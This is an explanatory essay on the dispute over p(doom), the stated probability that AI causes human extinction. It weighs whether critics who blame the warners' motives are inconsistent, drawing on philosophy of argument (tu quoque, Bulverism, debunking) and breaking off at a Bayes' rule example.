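# Are critics of p(doom) inconsistent? Judging political motives on both sides of the extinction-risk debate

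## The dispute: p(doom), political explanations and the charge of inconsistency

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term began in the AI industry and has since spread to the general press. Warners are people who think the probability is high enough to justify costly action, such as slowing or stopping the development of the most powerful systems. Their critics reject high estimates and explain them, at least in part, by money, ideology or group loyalty. A political explanation of this kind cites a person's interests or group and leaves their evidence aside. Defenders of the warners respond with the inconsistency charge, which is that the critics also have interests and groups but do not put their own low estimates to the same test.

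### How the numbers arise and how far they differ

Estimates of p(doom) rest on judgement. A passenger's risk of dying in a plane crash can be calculated from a century of records, but AI has never caused an extinction, and researchers have agreed on no model to use instead. Some estimates come from interviews with well-known people, and others come from surveys. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that the risk was between 10% and 20%, and called such estimates "a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who deny that forecasters have any special knowledge of the matter.

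The figures are also hard to check afterwards. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. If the deadline passes and humanity survives, that is only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

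The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% among the 1,321 people who answered, a mean of 16.2%, and a middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high answers, so "researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%" are both accurate reports of the same survey. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models and got a median of 10% with far less spread. This agreement is weak evidence because, as Kauk notes, the models probably reflect the human estimates in their training data.

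Much of the variation comes from who answers and what they are estimating. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the same question from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

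In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, asked a panel of experts about a narrower event, AI causing the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If AI comes to match or surpass the best human beings by 2030, the median was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is at least twice the panel's 2050 figure for fast progress, even though it concerns a worse event and a closer deadline.

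Individuals differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey paper, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, who considers it effectively zero. When informed people differ this much over a number they cannot check, it is natural to suspect that something besides evidence influences their estimates. Critics have directed this suspicion at the high estimates.

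### An early statement: Andreessen's essay of 2023

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's website in June 2023. Its political argument uses a distinction that economists take from American Prohibition, between "Baptists", who sincerely believe that a reform will save society, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it, as organised crime did when alcohol was banned. Andreessen claims that the Bootleggers win, because the Baptists supply the moral case but the Bootleggers shape the law. The reform then ends in regulatory capture, with rules that serve the firms they govern. He gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks came out much larger.

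The following month Andreessen made the point about AI more bluntly in a podcast interview, saying that big companies "want a government-protected cartel" in which only firms with many lawyers can compete. A spokesperson for his firm declined to say which companies he meant, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023).

Andreessen concedes that exposing a motive does not settle the matter. He writes that impugning the actors' motives "isn't sufficient" and that the arguments of Baptists and Bootleggers alike deserve consideration on their merits. He then offers two arguments on the merits. First, he argues that AI is mathematics and code, with no goals and no evolved drive to survive, so the idea that it would decide to kill humanity is a category error. Second, he argues that the position of those who warn of extinction is unscientific, because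 they name no testable hypothesis and nothing that would falsify it.

Andreessen returns to motives only after this. He says it is something he "would normally not do", but does it because the position is so unscientific and so extreme. He suggests that some AI developers proclaim their guilt to advertise the importance of their work. He also suggests that professional risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. Finally, he suggests that concern about AI risk has become a cult, one of a long line of Western movements that await an apocalypse.

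The order matters to the charge of inconsistency. On a generous reading, Andreessen rejects the warnings on their merits and uses motive only to explain why intelligent people hold a bad view. His remark about paid doomers is harder to read that way, because he tells the audience to give a statement less weight based on who pays the speaker.

### The exchange of September 2026

The same accusations returned in greater numbers three years later. In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% came in the discussion that followed. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and within days the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and SpaceX (Elon Musk) had urged a slowdown in AI development. Critics offered four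 political explanations, which are easy to confuse but each need different evidence.

The explanation closest to Andreessen's is that firms want rules that shut out rivals. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes how critics think this happens: alarm leads to regulation, the leading companies influence its drafting, compliance makes it too expensive for newcomers to experiment with new models, and the incumbents never face real competition. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, made the case from the anti-monopoly side, warning that letting the people who build AI decide how it is governed is the more immediate danger.

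Another explanation is that the firms warn of extinction to create hype, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and powerful products attract investors. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observed on 10 September that the warnings had come just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Benthall also grants that such worries are much older than the share sales and helped motivate many of the companies' founders. The timing therefore cannot explain where the belief came from, though it might explain why the alarm was so loud that month.

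On 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from damage that AI is already doing, just as public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard expressly sets aside what the executives believe. That makes the claim easier to defend, because a warning can distract whatever the speaker's reasons. It also makes the claim a weaker explanation, because showing that a belief is convenient for someone doesn't show that they hold it for that reason.

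The remaining explanation is social reward within a community, and has little to do with profit. Karpf (2026) wrote on 10 September, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that formed online with the aim of reasoning more clearly. Karpf argues that members' careers, fortunes and romantic lives are tied to the group, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. On this account, agreement brings standing and work, and doubt puts both at risk. Andreessen's remarks about a cult were a cruder version of this explanation.

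### Accusers on the left and the right

People in more than one political camp make the accusation. Lennard writes about "fascist billionaires" in The Intercept, a left-wing outlet. Bode, also writing from the left, argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the press's interest in doomsday misdirects attention from corporate power and from regulators who no longer function.

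On the right, Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, saw a familiar routine in which people stoke fear to enlarge government and pass money and power to their friends, this time benefiting Democrats before the midterm elections. Parker Thayer, a researcher quoted by Ough, traced the accounts that spread Coxon's posts to funding networks linked to Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic. Thayer called the affair the start of a well-funded public relations operation for Democrats who want to regulate AI.

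These explanations are hard to reconcile. Strom and Thayer say the purpose of the scare is to bring about regulation, while Lennard says the scare helps the industry avoid a reckoning over the harms it already causes. Both could be true if the firms wanted rules that are strict about hypothetical superintelligence and lax about data centres, but neither camp has to show this as long as it gives only its own explanation.

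Musk is harder to assign to one side of the debate. He has put the probability of doom at around 20%, runs an AI company and joined the call for a slowdown, but he also described the reaction to Coxon's posts as a "psy op" prepared long in advance.

The accusers also don't agree that the warners are lying. Karpf says that the warnings are more than marketing and that the people who give them "do believe what they are saying". On this view, the hype is a by-product. Karpf objects that the warners are "ideologues" rather than impartial scientists, so their sincerity gives outsiders no reason to share their belief. Andreessen's Baptists are sincere too. This version of the accusation is more serious than the charge of a cynical plot, which Alexander (2026) rejected in October as "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. It is also the easiest version to turn back on the critics.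 Unlike liars, sincere people whose interests or friends have biased their judgement usually don't know it, and a critic could be in that position as easily as a warner.

### The charge in numbered form

People began to turn the question of motive back on the critics almost at once. In 2023 TIME remarked that Andreessen was selling a future in which he was "heavily invested", his fund having backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 alone. Confino pointed out that Andreessen, the scourge of big technology companies, sat on the board of Meta. Alexander notes in passing that LeCun, who professes not to be worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. None of these remarks is a complete argument. Spelled out, the argument runs:

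1. Critics discount the warners' high estimates because of the warners' motives.
2. Critics have motives of their own for preferring a low estimate.
3. Critics do not discount their own low estimate on account of those motives.
4. Critics must therefore discount both estimates or neither.

Premise 1 raises the question of when the origin of a belief counts as evidence against it. It also requires that critics rely on claims about motive, which is open to doubt for those who, like Andreessen, argue on the merits first.

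Part of Premise 2 concerns money and careers, specifically whether the two sides' interests are similar in size and whether they push in opposite directions. The other part concerns party and ideology, and the test there is whether views on extinction risk divide along political lines at all.

Experiments on motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence to reach a welcome conclusion, are relevant to premise 3 because they compare how people treat evidence for and against their own side. Some critics would accept premise 3 but deny that it describes a fault. They hold that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof, so a low estimate is the default until someone gives a reason to change it.

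Step 4 depends on what a "you too" argument can show about the person it is aimed at, and on whether anyone can devise a single test of bias that is fair to both sides while the outcome is unknown.

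## What a "you too" argument can and cannot show

The inconsistency charge is a tu quoque (Latin for "you too") argument, which answers a criticism by pointing to the same fault in the critic. Textbooks usually class this kind of reply as a fallacy. In a standard example, a father tells his son not to smoke, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive, and the son answers that his father smokes too. That is true, but it doesn't make smoking any less unhealthy or addictive, so the father's advice is still as good.

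It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. On 25 September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Johnston (2026) wrote in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the critics spreading the story of a paid influence campaign were largely industry insiders and political groups, "with their own less-than-pure motivations". Even if all of this is true, it is evidence about the backlash and not about the chance that AI will cause extinction. Johnston also conceded that well-funded groups promote the warnings and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but complained that the backers of the backlash had received much less attention.

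A complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss as a fallacy than the son's reply, and some philosophers who study argument defend this kind of "you too" reply.

### When a speaker's inconsistency matters

The son in the example denies that his father has the right to lecture him, but he never claims that smoking is healthy. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, points out that this challenges the father's authority, which matters whenever a listener has to take something on trust. Aikin describes several ways a speaker's inconsistency can bear on that authority.

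A "you too" argument can give us reason to doubt a speaker's sincerity. Someone who regularly ignores his own advice may not believe it, and there is little reason to defer to an authority who doesn't believe what he says. Aikin adds two conditions. The lapse has to be a habit, because a vegetarian who eats ribs once is weak-willed but still sincere. The words and deeds also have to be close in time, because an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind. But doubts about sincerity do little to support the charge that critics of p(doom) are inconsistent, since a critic can sincerely believe both that people who warn about AI are biased and that AI is safe.

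Inconsistency can also be a sign of incompetence. Aikin imagines a father who warns against smoking while drinking too much. The father doesn't contradict himself, but he has a poor record of living well in general. This kind of evidence counts only if the person's failing overlaps with the subject he speaks about. Aikin doubts that the American moralist William Bennett's gambling discredited what he said about honesty and loyalty. A critic who quickly spots other people's interests but overlooks his own is probably not very good at spotting interests, so listeners should trust his account of the warners' motives less. They have much weaker grounds for trusting him less about neural networks, because understanding those may take a different skill.

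Sometimes the inconsistency is evidence that the advice can't be followed in practice. If someone has the means and motive to follow a rule and still regularly breaks it, the rule may be too demanding for anyone. "Discount what people say when they have a stake in it" could be such a rule. Most people who know enough about AI to give an informed estimate build it, study it, invest in it or campaign about it, so a critic who applied the rule strictly would have hardly anyone left to listen to.

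Aikin adds that the speaker can sometimes turn the reply to advantage, which he calls "tu quoque judo". The father who cannot stop smoking is good evidence that smoking is addictive. Similarly, a critic could say that failing to notice one's own bias shows how easily interests distort judgement, which was the original complaint about the warners. The move is legitimate, but it requires the critic to admit that the low estimate is biased too.

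Critics can also make a "you too" argument against people who warn of extinction while running AI companies, by saying that anyone who really feared extinction would stop building the technology. Aikin discusses a similar complaint about Al Gore, who campaigns against global warming but travels by plane. He compares Gore to a passenger in a train robbery who says that everyone should rush the robber but stays seated, because anyone who does it alone will be shot. Amodei was worried about this kind of problem well before he ran a company. Alexander quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hoped that the organisations building AI could be brought to cooperate on safety. But the comparison excuses only people who can achieve nothing by acting alone, and it is debatable whether the head of a leading AI company is one of them.

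The remaining use of inconsistency, exposing a double standard, is the closest to the charge against the critics. Aikin's example is a child who is sent to bed at 7:30 and objects that his father stays up much later. The objection fails because adults and children need different amounts of sleep, so the father is correctly applying one standard (get enough sleep) to both of them. A charge of double standards succeeds only if the two cases are alike in the relevant respect.

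These points carry more weight the more a speaker relies on being trusted. Matthews, in *Attacking authority*, argues that a "you too" argument works best against people who offer their own expertise as the reason to believe them. He describes an Australian marketing executive who began a television interview by explaining how effectively advertising changes behaviour. When later asked whether advertisers shared the blame for a rise in teenage smoking, the executive denied any real link. Matthews thinks the audience could fairly suspend its trust until the executive decided which of the two claims he believed.

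Criticizing a speaker achieves much less when listeners can check the speaker's reasons for themselves. Who pays Andreessen has no bearing on whether his argument that AI has no evolved drive to survive is sound. But LeCun and Hinton give bare figures, which people who accept them take largely on trust. The speaker's character and position are therefore more relevant to p(doom) than to most scientific questions.

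### The subjunctive form

So far the inconsistency has been in what someone actually said or did. *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, 2011) describes a variant called the subjunctive tu quoque, which is about what the speaker would say in a different position. Defenders of those who warn about extinction use it when they tell an investor that he would take the risk seriously if he had no money in AI.

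Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

- **P1.** In the present conditions, the speaker denies a claim.
- **P2.** In certain other conditions, the speaker would accept it.
- **P3.** Those other conditions are the appropriate ones for judging the claim, and the present conditions are not.
- **Conclusion.** The claim is true, or at least the speaker is not justified in denying it.

People who argue this way usually state only P2. Whether the argument is good depends mostly on P3, as two of the paper's examples show.

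In one example, a supporter of the death penalty tells an opponent, "You are against it now, but you would change your mind if someone tortured and murdered your child." P2 may well be true, but P3 is false, because grief and horror make it hard to decide on a proportionate punishment. Anderson and colleagues cite psychological work showing that victims tend to overestimate the harm done to them and perpetrators tend to underestimate it. A bereaved parent's desire for revenge is therefore irrelevant to what the law should do.

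In the other, a fan of the Tennessee Titans, an American football team, complains that the media unfairly portray its players as dirty. Someone replies that he wouldn't say so if he weren't a fan. Here P3 is true. Supporters play down their own side's fouls and exaggerate the other side's, so a person with no team is better placed to judge. The reply gives the fan a good reason to doubt his own view.

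The imagined swap gives the opponent of the death penalty a personal stake in the question, whereas it takes one away from the football fan. This difference doesn't settle every case. Anderson and colleagues also discuss politicians who favour "zero tolerance" in schools, with severe punishments for minor offences. They argue that these politicians judge badly because they are too far from the lives of the pupils they would punish, and would judge better if they imagined being punished this way themselves. Distance helps people judge a football match but hinders them in judging a school rule, so P3 needs a separate defence each time.

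### Lumer's objection

Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, a commentary on the paper, welcomes the subjunctive form as an addition to the theory but denies that it yields good arguments. For Lumer, a "you too" argument is properly a request. The person making it points out that two of someone's commitments clash and asks them to restore coherence by giving up at least one. The argument cannot establish which commitment is wrong. If I say both that it will rain and that it will stay dry, one of my statements is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

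P3 is supposed to fill this gap by naming the better conditions for judging, and Lumer tries several readings of it. If "appropriate" means that everyone in those conditions judges correctly, P3 is false, because people make mistakes in any conditions. If it means only "very favourable", P3 may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can also make mistakes in favourable conditions. P3 could also be a statistical claim that judgements made in one set of conditions are true far more often than judgements made in the other. But we could establish that only if we already knew which judgements were true, which is what the dispute is about.

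Anderson and colleagues answer with an example. You say that Odysseus never gets home in the *Odyssey*, but you would say something different if you read to the end. P3 here is that people who have finished a book know better how it ends. Anyone can accept this without knowing what happens to Odysseus, so the argument isn't circular.

Both sides have a point. The reply about Odysseus works because we can recognise the better position without knowing the answer. Lumer's statistical difficulty is most serious where nobody can check the answers, and extinction forecasts are an extreme case, because no one can count how often disinterested people have been right about the end of the world. The most anyone can do is take P3 from disputes that can be checked and argue that what distorts judgement there probably distorts extinction forecasts too.

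### Testing P3 on the critics

A defender who wanted the inconsistency charge to support the warnings themselves would have to argue that the critic, who invests in AI, denies the risk is high but would say it is high if he or she had spent those years among people who fear AI. The defender would also have to argue that being among those people puts someone in a better position to judge the risk.

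There is little reason to accept the last step. The swap replaces one set of interests and friends with another, as if the Titans fan had moved to a seat among the opposing team's supporters. The best case for P3 is that some warners have more information. A researcher inside a leading company may work with systems that the public hasn't seen. But the same job comes with a salary, shares and a circle of like-minded colleagues, which are the influences that critics complain about. Both sides also have experts, as the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun shows.

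In a better version, we imagine the critic with no stake on either side. P3 is then plausible for the same reason as in the football case. P2 is now the weak point, because a disinterested Andreessen might still reject the warnings on their merits. Lumer warns that the person addressed can deny P2 and normally knows his own mind better than the accuser does.

Occasionally we can see what a person believed before they had a financial motive. Alexander uses such a case against the critics' claim that company heads would not warn of extinction if they had no companies to promote. Amodei, who then had no job in technology, took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that profit did not produce the belief. It does not count against Karpf's explanation by social reward, because Eliezer Yudkowsky also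 took part in the debate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe him in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* as the central figure of the AI safety community. Amodei's finances changed after 2013, but the influence that Karpf has in mind was already present. Critics could offer the same kind of evidence, with the same limits, by showing that they were sceptical before they had money in AI.

The charge is strongest when it targets the critic's rule rather than the size of the risk. Anderson and colleagues also give an example of this, conservative commentators who opposed same-sex marriage to preserve "traditional marriage" but had themselves divorced several times. Traditional norms, applied consistently, would have kept them married to their first wives, which they would not have tolerated. P3 here becomes the claim that the only difference between the two cases is who suffers from the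 rule, and that this difference has no moral significance. If so, the commentators are using a double standard, and their stated principle is probably not what motivates them. Readers can accept this argument whatever they think of traditional marriage.

In the AI dispute, the rule is that a person's interests are a reason to discount that person's estimate. The critic applies it to the warners. Suppose someone dismissed the critic's own low estimate merely by naming the critic's investments. If the critic would object that this ignores the arguments, the critic doesn't accept the rule in general. This version of P2 is easier to support than a guess about what Andreessen would believe if his circumstances were different, because critics do sometimes face the accusation and their answers are on record. P3 is now the claim that the two cases differ only in whose estimate is discounted. Critics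 can contest that, but only by naming another difference.

### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

Defenders who make the charge may conclude either that the warnings stand, or that critics should apply the test to both sides or drop it.

The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, whom Matthews quotes, explained that an argument of this kind establishes that "this man is bound to admit" a claim, given his own principles or conduct, not that the claim is true. Whately saw nothing wrong with such arguments as long as the person using them didn't pass them off as proof that the claim is true.

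Suppose a reader thinks the risk is 10%. A critic tells her that the warners are all paid to worry, and she lowers her estimate to 2%. She then learns that the critic is paid to be optimistic. If she decides that she shouldn't have changed her estimate on the critic's word, she can go back to 10%, but she has no reason to go higher, because she has learned nothing new about AI. If she decides instead that payment is a reason for distrust, she should give less weight to both the warners and the critic, and her estimate will depend on her other evidence. In neither case does the critic's inconsistency give her a reason to believe the warnings. Inferring that the warnings are true because their opponents have bad motives would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief merely by its origin. Critics commit the same fallacy if they infer from the warners' motives that the warnings are false.

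The demand for equal treatment is more modest, and even Lumer's account allows it as a request to restore coherence. But Lumer insists that the inconsistency must belong to the person addressed or to an authority that person relies on. Andreessen's holdings therefore don't answer Karpf, and Strom and Lennard aren't inconsistent just because they contradict each other. Critics as a group don't hold a single set of beliefs that could clash. Anyone alleging inconsistency has to find a particular critic who discounts others' claims because of their motives, has a comparable motive, and makes an exception for it.

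The demand for consistency also applies to people who warn of extinction. Barnett and colleagues published their essay on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, and began it by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. A reader who dismisses the essay because its authors profit from building AI has to explain why a financial interest doesn't also count against people whose salaries come from donors who fear AI.

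### Three ways out for the critic

A critic who accepts the demand can meet it consistently by discounting both sides, but can then no longer offer a low estimate on personal authority, or cite LeCun's, and has to look for people with less at stake. Those people may not support a low estimate either. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Academics also have careers and friends that could bias their answers, but the survey shows that removing company money from both sides doesn't automatically leave a low number. A consistent critic can also discount a large interest more than a small one.

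Another option is to stop using motive as a reason for disbelief. The computer scientist Andrew Ng comes close to this in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in the AI newsletter The Batch. He first lists incentives for exaggerating the danger, including hype, regulatory capture and the chance to sell help with compliance. He adds that people who win attention with a mild warning may make stronger ones, and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said. But he also says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually sticks to the issues, and that people should be open about their own motives. He gives his own as strong support for the AI community and open source.

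Ng's letter is still mostly about motives, and declaring his sympathies is not the same as listing his financial interests. But the letter does show that a critic can consistently study why people believe in doom, as a historian might, while resting the case against them entirely on other arguments. The critic then has to supply those arguments, because "they are paid to say it" can at most explain an error that someone has already demonstrated.

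Finally, a critic can answer the charge of inconsistency by showing a relevant difference between the two sides, as the father can when his child complains about bedtime. The critic might argue that the warners' interests are much larger than the critics', or that those interests distort judgement more. Some say the two sides differ in what they are asking for, and that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

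A critic who wants to show that one side's estimates deserve less trust has to point to a difference that is relevant to how reliable those estimates are, as a child's need for sleep is relevant to bedtime. It is not enough that the warners are better organised or more irritating. The critic also has to accept the same difference when it favours the other side. Someone who says that billionaires' money discredits the warnings, for instance, has to say the same about billionaires' money spent on opposing regulation. Matthews allows that an inconsistency may have an innocent explanation, such as forgetfulness. A critic may also never have thought about his own interests, but he can't use that excuse once somebody has pointed them out.

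## When the origin of a belief counts as evidence against it

According to premise 1 of the inconsistency charge, critics discount high estimates because of the motives of the people warning of extinction. This can be reasonable or mistaken. Someone who learns that the owner's brother wrote a glowing restaurant review should trust the review less, but would be wrong to conclude that the food must be bad, because brothers also praise good restaurants.

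### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Anyone who rejected the ring because daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief merely by its origin. Chemists confirmed the ring through experiments that didn't depend on the daydream.

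In an essay from the 1940s, quoted in Futility Closet (2023), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of the fallacy "Bulverism" after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver realises that he will never need to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error. Lewis's rule is to prove the opponent wrong before looking for the causes of the mistake.

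Lewis illustrates the rule with a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Someone has to check the sum to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying the man's wishes will not reveal it. If the sum is wrong, his wishes may explain why. Andreessen's remark about paid doomers breaks this rule unless he had already shown that the warnings were mistaken.

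The rule works well for bank balances because anyone can check the sum. A figure like Hinton's 10% to 20% has no calculation that readers can check, so his reliability is part of the evidence, and it is not a fallacy to ask about it.

Lewis also separates ordinary causes of belief from reasons, which he treats as a special kind of cause. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his complaint that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes. But the same fact can both cause a belief and justify it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. "She believes AI is dangerous because she works at an AI company" could likewise describe a mere cause or a reason, since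 her job gives her both a salary and a close view of the systems.

### Influences that have nothing to do with the truth

The cause of a belief can still be troubling when it is not a reason for the belief. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction apparently because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

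Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it helped to produce a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Every belief has some such influence behind it, so not all of them can be grounds for giving a belief up. But some clearly are. Vavova's example is a person who discovers that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that people with good arguments can count themselves lucky if their upbringing inclined them towards the right view. Vavova replies that this would also let the hypnotised person ignore the hypnosis.

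A debunking argument tries to identify the harmful influences on a belief. It concludes that the belief is unjustified because its cause does not track the truth, which is a weaker conclusion than that the belief is false. One simple version holds that a cause undermines a belief only if it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. For example, if a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may well be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so. Similarly, if a campaigner would have warned of extinction whatever the evidence was, we learn nothing about the evidence from the warning.

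This test captures much of what people mean by "you would say that anyway", but it is hard to turn into a general rule. I believe that I am not a brain in a vat being fed false experiences, and I would believe it even if I were one. If failing the test were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit this one and almost everything else I believe about the world. Bourget and Mendelovici distinguish "modal" accounts of debunking, which concern what a person would believe in other circumstances, from "explanationist" accounts, which concern whether the facts help to explain the belief. They reject the modal accounts and find that explanationist accounts applied directly to beliefs have trouble with some cases too.

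Vavova avoids the problem by asking what evidence of error a person has. In her example, you watch a short video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and find the data convincing. The experimenters later reveal that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, that everyone who saw the cues found the data convincing, and that they cannot tell you which group you were in.

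You should now be less confident. You can't reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the lucky group. The experimenter can say "luckily nobody primed me" because that error is merely possible in her case, and she has no particular reason to think it happened. You have a 50% chance of having seen the cues, so the evidence makes the error probable in yours.

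Under Vavova's principle, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong.

Vavova rejects a stricter principle under which people must revise a belief unless they can independently show that they are reliable. Nobody could do that for all their beliefs, so the principle leads to general scepticism. No one has a record of correct forecasts of human extinction, so under the stricter principle, warners and critics alike would have to give up their p(doom) estimates. Under Vavova's principle, they would have to revise an estimate only if there were positive evidence that something had distorted it.

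Evidence of a distorting influence on belief can be stronger against one side of a dispute than the other. Vavova supposes that students tend to adopt the views of charismatic teachers, and that Harvard's leading philosopher was spellbinding while Oxford's was a bore. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, could reasonably have worried less about his own view if he had learned this. Karpf makes this kind of argument about the AI safety community when he says that its members face unusually strong social pressure to agree. Independent evidence of that pressure has to come from how the community works, not from the supposed absurdity of what its members believe.

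White is more sceptical that origins matter in themselves. As Vavova describes his view, Cohen should be troubled by the disagreement of equally capable people, rather than by where his belief came from. She answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but there would still be reason to doubt the belief. Her example is a useful warning against taking comfort from agreement within a group, whether of safety researchers or technology investors.

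Often a reader can't tell whether an influence has done harm. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that an irrelevant influence can then be a reason to investigate a belief further without being a reason to drop it. For example, someone might learn that a donor worried about AI pays a researcher's salary, but have no idea how much this affects the researcher's estimate. The sensible response is to read the researcher's arguments more carefully.

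### Four ways to accuse a witness of bias

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) looks at how people justify calling someone who disagrees with them biased. One way, which is a form of Bulverism, is to reason that we are right, so our well-informed opponents are wrong, and bias must explain their error. Ballantyne dismisses this reasoning because it would let anyone ignore every opponent, including those who know far more.

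Attributing a belief to bias is more justified when the evidence against it is overwhelming. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space, so bias is a fair explanation of why they still disagree. On a generous reading of his essay, Andreessen treats people who warn of extinction the same way. But this approach requires evidence that compels one answer, and the evidence on extinction risk doesn't seem to, since informed estimates of p(doom) range from about zero to 99%.

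A critic can also point to a specific factor known to distort judgement. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You attend a music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is right, because parents generally judge their own children too kindly. Ballantyne adds that the father's opinion deserves more weight if he is a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. "They are paid to worry" is an accusation of this type, and anyone who makes it should also look for anything that might counteract the bias.

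The remaining way to argue that an opponent is biased is to start from one's own neutrality. If I am unbiased and one of us must be biased, it is you. Ballantyne finds this initially promising but argues that people often have reason to doubt their own neutrality, because psychologists have found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, and that introspection seldom reveals it. He compares the accuser to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair her judgement while she still feels clear-headed. A pilot who knows this should not trust her fuel calculations just because they seem right, and needs an oxygen detector. The same applies to critics who feel no bias towards a low estimate and warners who feel none towards a high one.

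Ballantyne points out that even the argument from a specific factor gives the accuser no advantage if the same factor applies to the accuser, because the argument then debunks both people's beliefs.

### How much a motive should matter: a worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a motive should matter. Let H be the hypothesis that a disinterested, fully informed judge would put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. H is about what the evidence supports, so it could be true even if no catastrophe happens. The percentages below are probabilities of H, not of extinction.

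A listener starts with odds of 1:1 on H, or 50%, and then hears witnesses say "high" or "low". The witnesses are independent, which means that once we know whether H is true, one witness's answer gives no further clue to another's. For each statement, the listener divides the probability that the witness would make it if H is true by the probability that the witness would make it if H is false. The result is a likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

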